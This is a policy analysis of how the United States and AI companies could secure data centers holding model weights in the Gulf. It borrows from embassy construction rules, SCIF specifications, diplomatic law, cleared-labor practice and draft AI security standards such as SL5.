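Gulf governments want American chips, which gives the United States some leverage in data center deals even though none of those deals includes a new chancery in Washington. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, an analysis from mid-2025, cites reports that the UAE could buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies in Abu Dhabi. The campus there could eventually hold up to 2.5 million chips. At the reported rate, it would take five years to fill, and the operators would need replacements after that. The United States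 would therefore keep some leverage for as long as the UAE could not buy comparable chips elsewhere.

Investment conditions give the United States a little more leverage. Under one deal for Nvidia and Cerebras chips, the UAE had to invest a dollar in American infrastructure for each dollar it spent at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*. Emirati money in American data centers is the closest equivalent to a Gulf chancery in Washington, because American regulators can reach it. But the United States is unlikely to freeze billions of dollars of investment over a breach such as an Emirati customs officer opening a crate.

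Export bans are also too severe for most disputes. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) proposes contracts that automatically reduce a partner's computing quota if restricted suppliers or people gain access to the system, and restore it once auditors have verified a fix. A similar clause could cover construction, for example by delaying the next shipment of chips until the owner's inspectors have seen inside the walls of the secure zone.

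The host's bargaining power also grows as the project proceeds. Just Security notes that a Gulf state could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. The host can also refuse visas or delay cargo at the port.

Another difficulty is that a chip license matters most when the chips are about to ship, and by then the builder has usually poured the concrete and run the cables. If the Commerce Department wants to use licenses to influence construction, it has to tell developers the terms before they start building.

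The company that owns the weights may not take part in the negotiations. In Beijing, the US government negotiated terms for a building it would occupy itself. In the Gulf, it is trying to protect security but also to sell American technology before China sells its own. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes both aims in the AI Exports Program that President Trump launched in July 2025. A negotiator who needs a sale may quickly give up an expensive security demand, such as one about plumbers. IFP also says that the UAE agreements took a year of intensive high-level work, which the government could not repeat in dozens of countries. A standard set of building terms would save officials from inventing new ones for each deal.

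### Security terms and export rules in late 2026

Most of the public terms for the Gulf projects concern ownership, suppliers and access to chips. When Just Security reviewed the deals in mid-2025, it was unclear what physical security conditions the United States would impose, what compliance information it would receive or how it could punish violations.

Microsoft's arrangements in the UAE are better known. War on the Rocks reports that the company's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 came with an American board seat and pushed G42 to cut ties with the Chinese company Huawei. The chip license for a Microsoft-run site restricted access by people from embargoed countries or blacklisted organizations, but Emirati citizens and most of the Gulf's migrant workers could still enter. This restriction is the nearest public equivalent to an embassy's labor rules, though far weaker, because an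 embassy reserves its sensitive work for people the United States has cleared.

The wider American rules have changed repeatedly. In May 2025 the Trump administration abandoned a Biden-era rule on exports of chips and model weights, days before companies had to comply. In March 2026 it was considering a system based on order size. Orders of up to 1,000 top-end chips would get simplified treatment, while larger ones would need advance approval and a license. Buyers of 200,000 or more would have to invest in American data centers and might have to accept on-site inspections, according to Tom's Hardware. Inspections would be the most useful part of the system for construction security, if they began before the builders closed the walls.

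Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) describes a mixture of export controls, investment reviews and data rules, with still no comprehensive framework for data centers as of June. The Commerce Department had said it was developing supply-chain rules specifically for data centers but had not issued a draft.

When the United States gave the UAE a license exemption in July, it gave up an easy way to attach building conditions to each purchase, though the exemption made sense as a reward for a partner. It could still withdraw the exemption, but that would be a much bigger step than holding up one shipment. Saudi buyers still need licenses, so the Commerce Department has more room to ask for such conditions there. The department does not normally publish the terms of individual licenses. The November rule on remote access does not help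 with construction.

### What diplomatic status protects

Building terms cover construction. After that, an embassy relies on the Vienna Convention for legal protection, while a company relies on local law and its contracts.

| | Embassy | Company data center abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Host officials need the head of mission's consent | Police and inspectors enter as local law allows |
| Seizure | The host may not search the premises or seize property there | Courts or ministries can take servers |
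| Records | Archives and documents are inviolable wherever they are | Courts and regulators can demand data, passwords or keys |
| Shipments | The host may not open or detain a diplomatic bag | Customs officers can open any crate |
| Staff | Diplomats and foreign technical staff are immune from arrest | Employees answer to the local police |
| War or broken relations | The host must still respect and protect the premises | The host may use emergency powers |

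A diplomatic bag can be far larger than an ordinary bag, but it may contain only diplomatic documents and articles for official use, which excludes a cooling unit for a commercial server hall. A company could not solve the problem by renting a room in the embassy either, because the convention protects only premises used for the purposes of the mission.

Compelled access is probably the most serious gap. A court could order a local engineer to hand over a decryption key and might forbid the engineer from telling head office. A contract could entitle the company to compensation, but that would not remove the host's copy of the model weights. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the keys and the people who control them outside the country, although the chips in the data center still have to use the weights to run the model.

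Diplomatic law works best against police raids, court orders and customs searches, because the host would have to break its promise openly. It is weaker against secret intrusion. It did not stop the Soviets from bugging the Moscow chancery, and AFP notes that the United States dug a secret tunnel under the Soviet embassy in Washington. Governments also keep the promise partly because they have embassies of their own abroad, and very few have data centers abroad that they would worry about in the same way.

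### Could a data center borrow embassy status?

Estonia has come closest to this model, with what it calls a data embassy in Luxembourg that holds backup copies of critical government data and systems. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026), existing diplomatic law did not cover this arrangement, so the two countries signed an agreement to interpret the arrangement "in the spirit of the Vienna Convention". Luxembourg promises not to interfere, and Estonia keeps control of encryption and access. The data embassy is in operation, and Monaco has made a similar but more limited agreement with Luxembourg.

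An agreement like Estonia's could protect a data center from searches, seizures and orders to disclose data. It would not, by itself, control who built the center or what they put in its walls. Estonia can tolerate that risk more easily than an AI company could, because its backup can stay encrypted until an emergency. Estonia is also a government storing its own data in a friendly EU country, while an American company would need the US government to negotiate for it and the host to agree to give private property the same protection.

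Saudi Arabia has proposed to extend the idea to companies. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published in April 2025, would allow data centers to host a foreign entity's data and services under foreign law, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The draft describes three types of hub:

- **Private hub.** A foreign government would operate it alone, as DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) explains. This type is nearest to an embassy but does not suit a company acting by itself.
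- **Extended hub.** An approved third party would operate it under the foreign government's rules. An American cloud company might qualify, but only if the United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement.
- **Virtual hub.** A Saudi-registered company would operate it under the law of the customer's home country, with no need for an agreement between governments.

The details of the last two come from *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*, a blog post by the data center contractor Introl. According to the post, Saudi courts would have no access to private hubs and limited access to virtual ones. The virtual hub would be the easiest for a company to use and the easiest for Saudi Arabia to change later, since no other government would be party to it.

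The draft is mainly about jurisdiction over data. Putting the data under foreign law would not give an owner cleared builders, sealed shipments or the right to inspect a Saudi supplier's factory, and it would not guarantee immunity for staff unless a separate agreement added it. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* still listed the draft as not enacted in the spring of 2026. Saudi Arabia had its own reasons for proposing it. Analysts told Computer Weekly that embassy status could help the kingdom obtain chips that the United States was then restricting.

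The Tony Blair Institute paper, from May 2026, proposes "digital embassies" that could run live government services and sometimes AI systems on another country's soil, as well as store data there. Its most useful advice for a data center is to write down which powers the host and its contractors can never have, such as control over encryption keys and staff access, and then to rehearse what happens in a crisis. It also recommends checking subcontractors, software updates and telecom links. These recommendations to governments have no legal force, and the institute acknowledges that live AI systems are much less tested than backups. It expects such arrangements to appear first among trusted partners, perhaps inside NATO or the European Union, neither of which includes any Gulf states.

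The paper also raises a problem that better drafting may not solve. Governments know roughly how to respond when a mob attacks an embassy, but if a foreign data center loses power during a dispute, it may be hard to tell whether the host caused the failure, let alone what response would be fair.

American military bases offer stronger physical protection. The United States signs status-of-forces agreements with host countries, which commonly cover criminal jurisdiction, customs and the use of facilities, though the terms vary widely. On a base where American troops control entry, a host government would find it much harder to search a server hall or send in its own electricians. The United States could also restrict who works on construction and escort deliveries.

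Host governments grant bases for military purposes, so a commercial data center on one would need new permission. The host might reasonably ask why a private company should have the same privileges as soldiers. War on the Rocks calls data centers the new military bases, but it also notes that their arrangements "are not treaties" and that the United States has been closing or consolidating sites in the Middle East. A base might have room for a small hall that runs the most sensitive models, but finding power for a gigawatt campus would be much harder. Putting the hall there would also give an enemy such as Iran another reason to attack the base.

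## Grading the threat, dividing the building and certifying the plan

Once the two governments have agreed who may build, the owner has to decide how strict the security requirements should be. Under American rules, officials first rate the threat at the location. That rating determines the building requirements, and a construction security plan applies them to the individual project. The secretary of state then certifies the plan.

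The most detailed public rules are in *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), published by the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They cover these facilities, known as SCIFs, in the United States and abroad.

### From a threat rating to a category

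The State Department's Security Environment Threat List rates the technical threat in each location, meaning roughly the danger from bugs and interception. The SCIF specifications combine this rating with the building's vulnerability to produce three categories. The table shows some of the rules for each category. The rows on surveillance and searches come from the rules for sites outside embassy compounds, and the row on open storage from the rules for sites inside them.

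| | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and building | Critical or high threat, high-vulnerability building | High threat, low-vulnerability building | Low or medium threat |
| Surveillance of uncleared workers begins | With work on ordinary space next to the SCIF, if that comes first | Same as Category I | With work on the SCIF itself or its main utilities |
| Specialist search for hidden devices in a new SCIF | Required | At the accrediting official's discretion | At the accrediting official's discretion |
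| Open storage (secrets left outside safes) | To be avoided; approval case by case | Same as Category I | Only with cleared Americans in the building 24 hours a day |

A higher category also brings stricter rules on workers' clearances and on buying materials locally. Starting surveillance earlier makes sense because a worker in an ordinary office can drill into a wall shared with a secure room.

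The threat list and, normally, any document that links a location to its rating are classified, so a company can't look up the rating for Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. It can still use the method behind the ratings, which the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's 2020 edition of the specifications describes. Planners assess an adversary's capabilities and intentions, how exposed the building is, how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. They must also find out who occupies the neighboring buildings, and may need extra precautions where high-threat countries have a diplomatic presence. China and Russia both have embassies in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, so a company should not base its rating only on how friendly the host government is.

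Ratings can also change. When an embassy's technical threat rating rises, the agency using a SCIF there has to check the facility against the stricter requirements and record where it falls short, but the check doesn't fix structural problems such as an inadequate concrete floor. A data center owner would do better to build the frame and the secure zone for the worst rating it expects during the building's life, and to save money on things it can add later, such as guards.

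### Sites outside the ambassador's authority

The specifications have separate chapters for SCIFs abroad that fall under a chief of mission and those that do not. On an embassy compound, an agency that wants a new SCIF in an existing building needs the ambassador's written approval and the agreement of the embassy's counterintelligence working group. The room has to meet both the intelligence community's standards and the State Department's, and where they conflict, the stricter standard applies.

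At sites outside the ambassador's authority, the accrediting official, who approves SCIFs for use, makes more of the decisions. On an American military base, the official may accept other safeguards in place of construction surveillance technicians if the risk seems acceptable. On military facilities, the official may also let foreign firms do the general construction, as long as the site security manager sets out measures to counter the added risk.

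This second chapter is the closer model for a data center, which has no ambassador in charge. Its flexibility would suit a large commercial site, but its most generous exceptions assume a military site, where soldiers already control who comes in. A campus that G42 builds and operates has no equivalent. The exceptions also rely on an official who can read the intelligence on the host country and does not lose money if the opening is delayed.

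### Dividing the building

Any SCIF in an embassy sits inside the controlled access area, and separate controls keep visitors out of staff areas. The SCIF's boundary includes its floor, its ceiling and every duct, pipe and conduit that passes through it. Builders must make the floor and ceiling as strong as the walls and keep the openings few. Abroad, the SCIF must be surrounded by at least one more layer of security, such as a fenced compound with controlled gates, so that guards are likely to notice an intruder before the intruder reaches the walls.

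A server hall needs many openings for its large cooling pipes, heavy power feeds and fiber. The best option is probably to keep the secure zone small and put the pumps, chillers and transformers outside it. The many openings would still need guarding, but the mechanics who service the equipment would rarely have to enter the secure zone.

The embassy storage rules fit a data center badly. Embassy staff can lock their papers in an approved safe at night, which the specifications call closed storage, and a response force then has 15 minutes to answer an alarm, compared with five for open storage. A running model's weights can't be locked in a safe because they have to be in or near the chips day and night. The secure zone would therefore count as open storage for as long as it operated, and the embassy rules discourage open storage in Categories I and II. Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted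 until they are used would partly replace the safe. Guards at the gate of a ten-square-mile campus would find it hard to respond within five minutes, so they would have to be stationed close to the hall.

On an embassy compound, a SCIF where nobody is allowed to discuss secrets does not need soundproof walls. A company could apply the same exemption to its server halls and spend the savings on the control rooms, where people talk.

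### The plan that comes before the contract

A site security manager, who is responsible for day-to-day security, writes the construction security plan. The accrediting official must approve it before the construction contract is awarded. The U.S. Department of State requires each project to have its own plan, with a statement of work, a labor schedule, a procurement plan and rules for documents, personnel and procedures. If something on site departs from the plan, the manager has three business days to tell the accrediting official.

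The order matters because a contractor who has read the plan can include the cost of guards, inspections and delays in the bid. If the contractor learns of them afterwards, it will ask for more money, and the owner will be tempted to drop some of these measures.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center advises settling security plans before anyone designs the building, orders materials or signs contracts. A company that leases a hall in the Gulf may arrive after the developer has done all three. It could ask for the developer's security plan, but if there was none, its remaining choices are to rebuild the secure zone inside the existing building or keep the most valuable model weights somewhere else.

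The same guidance warns that manufacturers may be wrong when they advertise prefabricated units as built to SCIF standards and ready for accreditation without changes. Buyers of modular server halls should be equally suspicious of similar claims.

No builder meets every requirement exactly, so the rules allow mitigations and waivers. A mitigation is a different method that gives at least equal protection, and the accrediting official can approve it. A waiver permits a real departure from the standard. The specifications are based on ODNI's intelligence directive *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), which bars the official who accredits a room from granting its waivers. The agency must also report each waiver to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center within 30 days.

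An agency also needs a waiver to exceed the standard, probably because agencies share SCIFs. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires every agency to accept a SCIF that another has accredited without a waiver, which would be harder if each agency added its own requirements. AI companies could benefit from the same arrangement. If several model owners agreed on one standard for a hall, the developer would not have to satisfy different inspectors for each tenant.

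Separating the two officials is probably the easiest of these practices to copy. It costs almost nothing, and it stops the manager under pressure to open a hall from excusing its faults.

### Who sees the drawings

Nearly every office was named on the Moscow drawings, and the State Department's control over its other designs was no better. According to GAO's *Embassy Blueprints* (1987), 16 firms had contracts to design communications centers at 49 diplomatic posts. These centers handle an embassy's coded messages, so their drawings were among the most useful a spy could get. State's regulations required the firms to have security clearances, but 10 of the 16 lacked them.

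Congress had already acted on the problem in 1986. A provision now in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code gave the secretary of state 90 days to issue regulations that let contractors see designs and blueprints only if they followed set security procedures. By the time GAO published its findings in April 1987, the department had hired a contractor to write procedures for handling blueprints and had begun to screen foreign bidders before giving them copies. GAO thought the department was "moving aggressively". Still, the clearance requirement had existed all along and nobody had enforced it, which shows the risk of relying on a written rule.

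The SCIF specifications leave the handling of drawings to each project's construction security plan. That would be a reasonable approach for a data center too, where designers, contractors and equipment suppliers often work from a shared digital model of the building. The owner could keep the secure zone in a separate file and give only its outline to companies that don't need the details. The companies that need the full file are mostly those that design the zone's electrical, network and alarm systems, and there may be few enough of them to vet one by one. The owner should also check from time to time that this vetting has been done.

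### What the secretary of state certifies

The 1987 certification requirement is section 160 of Public Law 100-204, which Congress passed that December, after the Moscow scandal. It applies to major renovations as well as new buildings, and the secretary of state has to certify three things to the House and Senate foreign affairs committees:

- the government has taken adequate steps to secure the construction project;
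- the finished building will adequately protect both classified information and the people who work there;
- there is a plan to keep the building secure afterwards, including the staff and technical measures this will take.

The law also required a certificate before anyone could move into buildings already under construction, such as the unfinished chancery in Moscow.

The secretary must first consult the director of national intelligence, who now holds the duty that the law assigns to the director of central intelligence. A director who disagrees with a certification must tell the secretary in writing. The chairmen of the two committees may see the objection along with the rest of the documents, but it does not stop the project.

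This modest power addresses a failure in Moscow, where the intelligence agencies had warnings for years and did not press them hard enough. An official who has to sign an objection or stay silent is easier to hold to account afterwards. Since the documents are classified, outsiders can't tell how often intelligence chiefs have objected or whether objecting changed anything.

Under its 2002 manual, the State Department refers all new office buildings and any other project that costs $1 million or more to Congress, and handles the rest internally. The under secretary for management may sign in place of the secretary. Because the under secretary oversees both the bureau that builds embassies and the bureau that inspects them, the intelligence chief's outside opinion is more valuable.

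In an emergency, staff may repair a fault that threatens lives, the building or national security without prior approval, but they must immediately report what they did, who did the work and how they protected the area. Their precautions have to be good enough for the department to approve the work afterwards. A data center would need a rule like this much more often than an embassy does, because pumps, power supplies and servers often fail.

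### Inspections from the first day to the last

A 2002 agreement between the State Department's security and building bureaus describes what the inspectors do at each stage of a new embassy office building:

1. **At the start**, they review the certification documents and the site's temporary security systems, and conduct the baseline search for hidden devices.
2. **Midway**, they check how the project has protected its shipments and look at any permanent security systems that workers have begun to install. They also repeat the search.
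3. **At the end**, they work through a checklist that includes walls, alarms, cameras, telephones, generators and shielded enclosures. They also review the project's security documents.

The inspectors have 30 working days to produce a draft report, including any minority reports from team members who disagree. The two bureaus then meet within 15 working days. Each finding requires a written answer, and the inspectors issue a final memorandum of compliance only when all findings are closed. Staff may move in sooner if the remaining faults are minor.

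The structural concrete is already in place by the midpoint inspection, so the inspectors have to trust the surveillance technicians who watched the crews pour it. A data center would benefit from additional inspections before each important pour in the secure zone and before workers close the cable routes. Each new hall would also need its own final inspection, since campuses open in phases.

Nine weeks of paperwork would be expensive for a company. If a finished hall held $1 billion of chips that last five years, leaving them idle for those 45 working days would waste about $35 million of their value. The owner could avoid most of this loss by having the inspectors do their work before the chips arrive and by accepting minor faults on a fixed repair schedule, as the State Department does. The owner should be far less willing to accept an unfinished inspection of the walls.

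### Which SCIF rules apply now

The current version of the specifications is 1.5.1, from July 2021. It added a chapter on officers from close allies who work inside American SCIFs and left the rules on construction abroad unchanged from 2020.

Accounts of what has happened since then conflict. Fisher writes in *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) that a January 2025 memorandum from the director of national intelligence gave all SCIFs in the United States until the end of 2028 to meet the directive's standards. In *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025), Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore describe a new standard that requires much more shielding as though it were already in force, and say that defense contractors had to submit compliance plans by the end of 2025. But Cushman & Wakefield, a property firm, reports in *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) that a memo of May 4, 2026, withdrew the requirement for those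 plans. According to the firm, version 1.5.1 still governs and a revision is coming.

Cushman & Wakefield's account is probably the most reliable on this point because it identifies the specific version and memo. Fisher's article came out two months after the memo and still gives the 2028 deadline, so some people in the industry may not know about the change. Cushman & Wakefield says the timing now depends on individual programs and the agencies that sponsor them.

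A data center owner borrowing from the specifications should name a dated version in the contract to avoid later disputes over what the builder promised. The next version will probably require more shielding, so it would be sensible to leave space and structural strength for it. Cushman & Wakefield estimates that planning, building and accrediting an ordinary SCIF, a far smaller project than a server hall, takes 12 to 24 months or longer.

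### What AI standards have borrowed

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the AI standard closest to the embassy model. It is a first draft, dated March 2026 and released in May, that Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out for RAND in 2024. A site at this level should plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The draft compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

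The draft concentrates on measures that a company has to plan years ahead, including construction. It takes most of its rules for buildings from the SCIF standards and changes three main terms:

| | SCIF rules | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What the building protects | Sensitive compartmented information | The most capable AI models and related secrets |
| Who may enter alone | People with government clearances | People with the company's own top vetting grade, always in pairs |
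| Who accredits the building | An intelligence agency's accrediting official | The company's chief security officer or site security manager |

Its zones are also familiar. Any system with a network connection to the protected information must be in a Red Zone, which has SCIF-style walls, alarms and entrances. A Black Zone has no such connection, though it may be in the same building. The Red Zones contain smaller Weight Enclaves, where the machines can use the model weights directly. Each enclave must be within a single facility and has a physical limit on how fast data can leave. This is a better plan for a builder than treating the whole data center alike, because the strictest rules apply only to the enclaves.

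The change of accreditor is the weakest part. Under the SCIF rules, the site security manager writes the plan and someone else approves it, but the SL5 draft would let the same manager accredit the building. A chief security officer is more senior but still works for the company that wants to open the hall. The draft is more candid about vetting, and raises the question of whether private companies can screen their staff well enough on their own or will need the government's help.

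The draft would also be hard to apply in the Gulf. Its SL5 network is cut off from all outside networks and meant for development, training and internal use, whereas a commercial campus in Abu Dhabi has to answer customers' requests. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is closer to what such a campus would need. It describes purpose-built SL5 sites for running trained models, with devices that let data flow in only one direction, and says companies could build them now from proven technology. But it recommends them for national security and emergency response, which are a small part of the market.

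The US government's own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), is less useful to a builder. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), successor to the bureau that examined the Moscow chancery's concrete in 1987, published it in July 2026 as SP 800-239. The draft groups a data center's machines by function into four zones, for computing, storage, user access and management, but does not specify walls. It leaves the building, the site perimeter, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to a separate initiative. NIST took comments until September 25. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, suggests that the draft's contents may end up in federal procurement requirements.

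The draft still helps identify which rooms matter. Administrators use the management zone to configure and monitor everything else, so a spy who reaches it might not need to enter the computing hall. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the American think tank Foundation for American Innovation, makes a similar point about management networks, where a single compromise can spread across a whole cluster. The room with the administrators' consoles should therefore have walls as good as those around the chips.

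The gap analysis compared widely used standards, such as NIST's security controls and the international standard ISO 27001, with what a site for training AI needs. It found that the standards were not designed for that purpose and that, outside classified work, they rarely require enough protection against emanations. The foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to an existing standard rather than writing a new one, and the SL5 Task Force has taken the same approach. But the analysis assumes a data center with one owner and one tenant. In the Gulf, several companies may share a site, and it is often unclear which should pay for a wall.

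More detailed building rules may be coming. A July workshop program published by NIST (2026) lists talks on "AI705", an adaptation of the SCIF directive for AI data centers, and on a RAND standard for Security Level 3. In RAND's scheme, level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, not a determined government. It could be a sensible minimum for the parts of a Gulf campus outside the secure zone, but it would be too weak for the zone itself if the host's intelligence service wanted to get in.

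### Who could certify a data center abroad

A certificate matters only if the certifier can find problems and is free to report them. The host government is unsuitable because it is one of the parties the certificate is meant to guard against. The company is better placed to find problems but has a reason to play them down. A RAND report on the governance of AI security notes that competition between companies raises doubts about whether they can regulate themselves.

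Outside auditors would be more independent, but the recent record is discouraging. According to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*, the Pentagon has suspended its plan to make many contractors get cybersecurity certificates from approved private assessors, though it still enforces the underlying security rules. A data center abroad would be even harder to audit, because private assessors normally can't see the intelligence on the host's capabilities.

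That leaves the US government, which already approves secure rooms in private hands. Fisher puts the number of secure areas in the private sector at more than ten thousand. But those rooms hold government secrets, and no agency has the job of approving rooms for a company's own model weights. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that data centers lack the official critical infrastructure designation that triggers federal coordination and security standards. As a result, no federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to them or leading the response to an attack. A data hall in Abu Dhabi is even less likely than one in the US to have an agency looking after it.

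The Department of Commerce is the most plausible certifier. It licenses the chips, and its agency NIST is already writing the guidance. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, argues that a dedicated standard would let governments set security conditions for exports. Commerce could then require a certificate for the secure zone before it licensed the chips for it. But the department also wants to sell American technology, and it has already exempted approved buyers in the UAE from licensing. It would need someone who can object to its decisions, as the State Department has under section 160. Congress could give the director of national intelligence the same duty to object in writing and let the relevant committees read the objections.

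Without such a law, a dissent might not reach anyone outside the company. A site security manager who thinks a hall is unsafe can tell the chief security officer, who may have promised the board an opening date. A contract could require that any written objection go to the boards of both the model owner and the chip owner before the weights arrive. The model owner could then keep its best weights at home and use the hall for models that are already public. The State Department had no similar option in Moscow, where an embassy without secure offices was of little use.

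## Using cleared American labor

The construction security plan must specify who will do each job on the site. Under American rules, eligibility depends first on nationality, and jobs in which a worker could hide something and cover it up the same day also require a security clearance.

### Which jobs need a clearance

The table shows the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's labor rules for SCIFs abroad that are outside embassy compounds.

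| Job | Category III (lowest threat) | Categories I and II |
|---|---|---|
| General construction | US citizens and US firms | Same |
| Finish work | Americans with a secret clearance | Americans with a top secret clearance |
| Major utilities for a new SCIF | Uncleared workers, with surveillance technicians watching | Same |
| Demolition and debris removal in an existing building | Uncleared workers, with technicians or cleared escorts watching | Same |
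| Renovating a SCIF | Top secret-cleared workers, or secret-cleared workers with a top secret-cleared escort | Same |

Finish work means closing up walls, sealing wallboard, fitting trim and floorboards, and painting. It is sensitive because the finish crew is the last to see inside the walls. General construction requires only US citizenship, so an uncleared American plumber still has to work under surveillance.

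The distinction works better for wallboard than for concrete, because a crew that pours a column also permanently seals it, yet pouring seems to count as general construction. A data center's plan could instead require vetted workers for any job that the next crew can't check. In the secure zone, those jobs would include pouring the floor over buried conduits, pulling fiber and wiring the door controls.

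State Department standards determine when foreign firms may do general construction on embassy compounds and which clearance the finish crew needs. Demolition rules are also stricter on these compounds, where only Americans with top secret clearances may demolish anything inside an existing SCIF or break through its outer walls.

Where officials allow foreign workers, the site security manager collects their personal details and, if local law permits, their fingerprints. The manager then has the workers checked against police and security files, including the host country's, and against the CIA's records. Nobody from a country with a critical technical threat rating may work on a SCIF. A company in the Gulf could ask the host's security service for the same checks, but it would be relying on the service it was worried about. Those checks might still catch a criminal or someone working for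 a third country.

Two of the smaller rules would cost a data center almost nothing. The first requires the manager to list everyone who has worked on the project and keep the list in the building's permanent security file. The list would be valuable if someone found a strange device in a wall five years later. The second requires the manager to report any worker's departure under unusual circumstances, so that officials can consider whether espionage was involved.

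### Cleared builders or watched builders

An owner can vet the builders thoroughly beforehand or watch them while they work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) requires construction surveillance technicians only for projects abroad that use uncleared contractors, so an owner whose entire crew holds top secret clearances does not need them.

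Technicians, who have special training in surveillance, screen workers and inspect their work. When uncleared workers install the main utilities, technicians have to watch the points where pipes and cables enter the SCIF, and watch again as crews fill in the trenches. At the end of the work, they clear and secure their areas before handing them to the guards. *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, a 2025 article by Bonham and Brown, two designers at the engineering firm AECOM, adds that technicians check whether the work follows the design documents. A technician might notice a conduit that isn't on the drawings, which an ordinary guard would probably miss.

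Cleared American guards control the gates. They screen every uncleared worker and vehicle entering or leaving, keep out electronic devices and weapons, and make random checks inside the site. These guards need a top secret clearance on an embassy compound and a secret clearance elsewhere. Local guards may search people and toolboxes under the American guards' supervision, but may not move around the site unescorted. The site security manager runs the whole system and should have access to the site at any hour.

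Watching uncleared builders takes fewer clearances than clearing them all, though the saving depends on the number of watchers. The American rules set no fixed ratio and leave it to each project's plan. Suppose a job needs 300 builders. At the ratio the Soviets used in Washington, about three watchers for every ten workers, the owner would need 90 technicians, each with a top secret clearance and a trade. The ratio the Americans had in Moscow would require only 8 to 15, but that ratio is a poor model. Even at the Soviet ratio, the owner would need about 70 percent fewer clearances and could hire the builders locally at local wages.

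A technician watching a crew has to be looking at the right moment, and in a server hall a worker's body or a rack can easily hide what the hands are doing. With cleared builders, the owner relies on a background investigation that may be several years old. A data center could sensibly use vetted workers for the cabling, control rooms and closing of walls in the secure zone, and local crews watched by technicians for the heavy work around it. The technicians would need to understand fiber and cooling controls as well as carpentry.

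Bonham and Brown make two other points that apply to a data center. They say that security officials interpret the same SCIF rules differently from one project to the next, so a contractor who has built one secure room can't assume the rules will be interpreted the same way for another. They also want the site security manager to join the design meetings instead of only reviewing the finished drawings.

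The labor rules also get stricter just before the building opens. Once a SCIF has its interim accreditation, the owner can bring in furniture and computers, but everyone who enters must either be cleared for the secrets kept there or be escorted at all times. Bonham and Brown note that this makes it hard to fix the last construction defects. The problem would be worse in a data center, because the suppliers' technicians arrive with the racks at about that stage.

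### How the Beijing embassy was divided between two workforces

At the Beijing embassy, the State Department planned to keep the Chinese and American workforces apart by bringing them in at different times. The most sensitive work was to go into an eight-story tower. ENR, which visited shortly before the American phase, describes three stages:

1. A Chinese subcontractor, Beijing Construction Engineering Group, built the tower's foundations and the frame of a lower building for ordinary work.
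2. The project would then "sterilize the site", in the words of P.K. Bagchi, its director, by removing all foreign workers and materials. About 300 Americans with top secret clearances would build the tower over two years, entirely from American materials, with specialist teams installing certain items.
3. Chinese crews would return for finishing work, landscaping, the garage and the buildings around the perimeter.

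The finishing work in the last stage was presumably outside the sensitive rooms, since today's rules would reserve finishing work inside them for cleared Americans. But the plan went further than today's SCIF rules by calling for cleared workers to build the tower's whole structure as well as finish its interior, which was a reasonable precaution after Moscow.

The later record fits the plan. According to the U.S. Embassy's *New Embassy Complex in Beijing Fact Sheet*, construction began in May 2004, the building reached its full height in April 2007, and the dedication was in August 2008. The whole complex cost $434 million. AFP counted about 500 American workers in 2006, more than ENR's 300, perhaps because AFP included supervisors and guards or because the crew had grown.

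The embassy also says that 10,000 local workers helped build the complex. That figure probably counts everyone who worked there at any time, so it would be misleading to say that only 3 percent of the workforce had clearances. Still, the figure suggests that the Americans reserved scarce cleared labor for one building and used Chinese labor heavily elsewhere.

Bagchi told ENR that clearing a pool of 1,200 candidates might take up to 5,000 interviews. Some cleared workers moved from one embassy project to the next around the world, but there were too few for all the embassies under construction, so the contractor held open houses to recruit more. Anyone who broke the strict rules on behavior could be sent home. The contractor was a joint venture of Zachry, from Texas, and Caddell, from Alabama. According to the U.S. Embassy's *About the Embassy*, Zachry had also been part of the cleared joint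 venture that won the Moscow rebuilding contract in 1996, which suggests that few companies do this work.

The foundations were the weak point in the Beijing sequence. In Moscow, the KGB had planned to reach the upper floors through the foundations. American crews in Beijing could control every channel above that level, which would have made such a route much less useful, but they still had to trust or inspect what lay below. A data center owner who copies this sequence should have American crews build the secure zone's floor slab and underground cable routes.

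Emptying a large AI campus would be impractical. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi would cover ten square miles, 640 times the area of the 10-acre Beijing embassy, and work on the other halls would have to continue. The owner could instead fence off the secure hall, give it a separate gate and admit only the vetted crew.

### Which companies may win the contract

The workers' employers also have to meet nationality rules. Section 4852 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code reserves diplomatic building and design contracts worth more than $25 million for American companies. It also reserves such contracts of any value if they involve technical security, unless the technology is low-level. An exception covers countries whose laws ban American contractors, but the secretary of state must first tell Congress what the department has done to persuade the host country to allow them.

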